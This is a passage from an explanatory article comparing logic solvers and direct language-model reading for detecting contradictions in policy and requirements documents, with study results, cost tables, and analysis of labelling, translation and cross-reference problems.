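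PolicyLint, an older tool, reported five contradictions, all false alarms, and PoliGraph, which filters PolicyLint's results, rejected all five. The language models flagged about 120 contradictions across four combinations of model and prompt. Two authors reviewed them and confirmed 18. Adding a precise definition of "contradiction" to the prompt raised precision from 9.1% to 26.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 17.1% to 25.0% for Gemini. Without the definition, the models flagged superficial differences, such as when a policy named WhatsApp's Irish company as the service provider and its American company as the contact for privacy questions.

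Aryal and colleagues couldn't measure recall, because nobody had a complete list of the contradictions. Of the 18 confirmed contradictions, 15 were found by only one of the four combinations, though not always the same one, and none were found by all four. If each combination found most of the contradictions, their results would overlap far more, so the policies probably contain some that all four missed. The whole study, which included several other tasks, cost about $350, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for contradictions.

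*Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering*, a study of car requirements by Volkenandt and Rumpe published in April 2026, reports much better scores. It started with 2,497 real requirements in German from nine documents. GPT-4o wrote two contradictory versions of each requirement and paraphrased the results, which gave 21,627 pairs divided equally into contradictions, restatements and unrelated requirements. The study did not search for contradictions already in the documents. On 20,000 of the pairs, GPT-4o chose the right category 97.4% of the time. Its F1 score for contradictions alone, which combines precision and recall, was 96.8 out of 100. GPT-4o mini scored 95.8 after automatic prompt tuning.

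These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would find conflicts in the original documents. GPT-4o judged contradictions it had written itself, each a variation on a single sentence. The compatible pairs were also easy, because they were either paraphrases or requirements about unrelated matters. The test included no pairs that deal with the same subject and differ in some detail without conflicting, which are the pairs Policy Central has difficulty with. Even a little more paraphrasing raised the models' error rates by 40% to 75%.

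The 2,497 original requirements form about 3.1 million pairs, so a model that wrongly flagged one compatible pair in a thousand would leave an engineer about 3,100 false alarms to read.

| Study | Test | Precision for contradictions | Recall for contradictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, thorough mode | 302 pairs, passages supplied | 40% | 88% | $1.95 |
| Baker and colleagues, thorough mode | same pairs, system finds the passages | not reported | 62% | $1.60 for one procedure against two others |
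| Aryal and colleagues | ten whole policies | 9–26% | unknown | $350 for the whole study |
| Volkenandt and Rumpe | 20,000 pairs, contradictions written by GPT-4o | F1 of 96.8 with GPT-4o | F1 of 96.8 with GPT-4o | not reported |

### Where a reader and a solver disagree

Direct reading also uses the word "contradiction" more loosely than a solver does. One worked example in Policy Central's prompts has two rules about the use of force. Officers must report it within four hours according to one, and no later than 24 hours afterwards according to the other. The example's label is "Conflict". But an officer who reports after three hours obeys both rules, so a solver would find them consistent. Several other examples in these studies have the same problem:

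| Passages | Label in the study | What a solver would find |
|---|---|---|
| report within 4 hours / within 24 hours | conflict | consistent, and the 24-hour rule is redundant |
| a 20-hour minimum / a 16-hour minimum | conflict | consistent, and the 16-hour minimum is redundant |
| design for oil as cold as −35 °C / as cold as −25 °C | contradiction | consistent if "minimum" means the coldest oil that the part must withstand |
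| the commander must approve purchases over $500 / a supervisor may authorise up to $1,000 without further approval | conflict | consistent in LTL, because a permission adds no constraint |

A reviewer would want to see all four pairs. Whoever wrote "24 hours" probably didn't know about the four-hour rule, and an officer who reads only one document may miss the shorter deadline. A consistency check would miss these problems, but the redundancy test would flag the two deadlines and the two minimums. The rules on purchases require a logic that can express permissions, such as defeasible deontic logic.

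Because of this difference, recall in these studies doesn't measure how many logical conflicts a model finds. Policy Central's test includes 75 of its 302 pairs because they give different numbers for the same topic. Pairs like the two deadlines could therefore make up a good part of the 26 conflicts.

The solver's answer depends just as much on the translation. Another conflict from the police library is between "must attend a two hour refresher training annually" and the same sentence with four hours. The solver reports a conflict if the rules are translated as "hours = 2" and "hours = 4", but not if they are translated as "hours ≥ 2" and "hours ≥ 4". Both results are correct for the formulas given, and only someone who knows the department can decide which pair describes the training requirement correctly.

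If the formulas are right, though, the solver's result covers every trace and every group of rules in the set. Having a language model read the rules does not guarantee that coverage. Baker and colleagues warn that a report of no conflicts from Policy Central is not evidence that the library has none. All three studies of direct reading also look only for conflicts between pairs of statements, and Volkenandt and Rumpe explicitly exclude conflicts that arise only among three requirements.

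A person will immediately see that "every request must be granted" and "requests will not be granted" contradict each other, whereas a solver needs someone to add the scenario F request (a request eventually occurs). A language model would probably detect the contradiction without that scenario too, and it doesn't need a linking axiom to match "grant" with "approve" in an office. But it may also rely on a false assumption, which, unlike an axiom, doesn't appear in any list that a reviewer can check.

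### Cross-references, undefined terms and distant exceptions

Both routes work best when everything relevant to a rule is in one place. Suppose page 3 of an office handbook requires the agent to grant every request at once, page 40 forbids grants during an alarm, and page 80 says the rule on page 3 doesn't apply during alarms. The handbook is consistent. But a translator that reads one paragraph at a time would turn page 3 into G(request → granted), without the exception, and the solver would report that the rules are unrealizable. Translating page 80 as a separate permission to refuse requests wouldn't fix this, because a permission in one formula doesn't weaken another formula.

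A model that compares passages in pairs would make the same mistake. It would report a conflict between pages 3 and 40 unless it also received page 80. If it compared pages 3 and 80, it would find a rule and its exception, which is not a conflict under Policy Central's prompts.

Datla and colleagues chose whole paragraphs because single sentences lost too many qualifiers. They still list errors caused by information elsewhere in the document, including rules that apply to the wrong people because the relevant words are in a cross-reference. Nested exceptions and conditions outside the paragraph cause other errors. The system can also blur "may", "should" and "shall", which would turn a recommendation or a permission into a duty and could create a conflict that the text doesn't contain.

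Manas and colleagues removed most cross-references from the traffic rules before translation by merging each rule with the passage it referred to. This improves the individual formulas, but it means GPT-4's 72.9% doesn't include the work of following references. For a whole traffic code, a person would have to do this merging for every rule, or a program would have to do it and would make mistakes of its own.

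More context doesn't automatically solve the problem for direct reading either. Baker and colleagues let the model that judges pairs fetch the surrounding text on demand. This corrected 24 of its 302 answers but made 24 others wrong, at 3.7 times the cost. Some of the new errors were false conflicts with irrelevant neighbouring rules. In a trial with 18 pairs, giving the model whole documents used about 39 times as much text and made no clear difference.

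Someone has to decide what an undefined term means, and the two routes differ in how visible that decision is. German law requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep the vehicle under control. Manas and colleagues replaced this with a speed below a maximum limit to give the rule a definite meaning. Anyone who reads the formula can see this choice and object that a car can slide off an icy road well below the limit. The replacement can also hide a conflict. If another rule set a minimum speed of 60 km/h, it could conflict with the original rule on ice, but not with a maximum of 100 km/h.

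When a language model checks the text directly, its verdict may not show how it interpreted an ambiguous term. TikTok's privacy policy promises not to share personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but elsewhere says the company shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Gemini flagged this as a contradiction, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed it because the second statement might cover targeted advertising. If the company means only other kinds of advertising, the statements can both be true. A translator would have to decide whether "advertising" includes the targeted kind before a solver could compare the two statements.

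A vague rule can also become too strict when it is turned into code. One policy that Bhat and colleagues used forbids agents from calling tools before they have the necessary information, but does not define "necessary", and the resulting checks were cautious. Together with the other checks, they made agents safer, but agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. In a larger set of rules, an overly strict reading of one rule could block an action that another requires.

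Some rules never reach the solver or the model. Policy Central's first full test lost 67 of the 127 related pairs before any model compared them, because of faults such as parts of split files overwriting each other. Later versions still missed the sentence "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", because the model that extracts requirements treated it as a description. If another document set an eight-hour day, neither the solver nor the model could find the conflict. A developer can catch some of these gaps by keeping a reference from each rule to its source passage, as Datla and colleagues do, and having someone review the passages that produced no rule.
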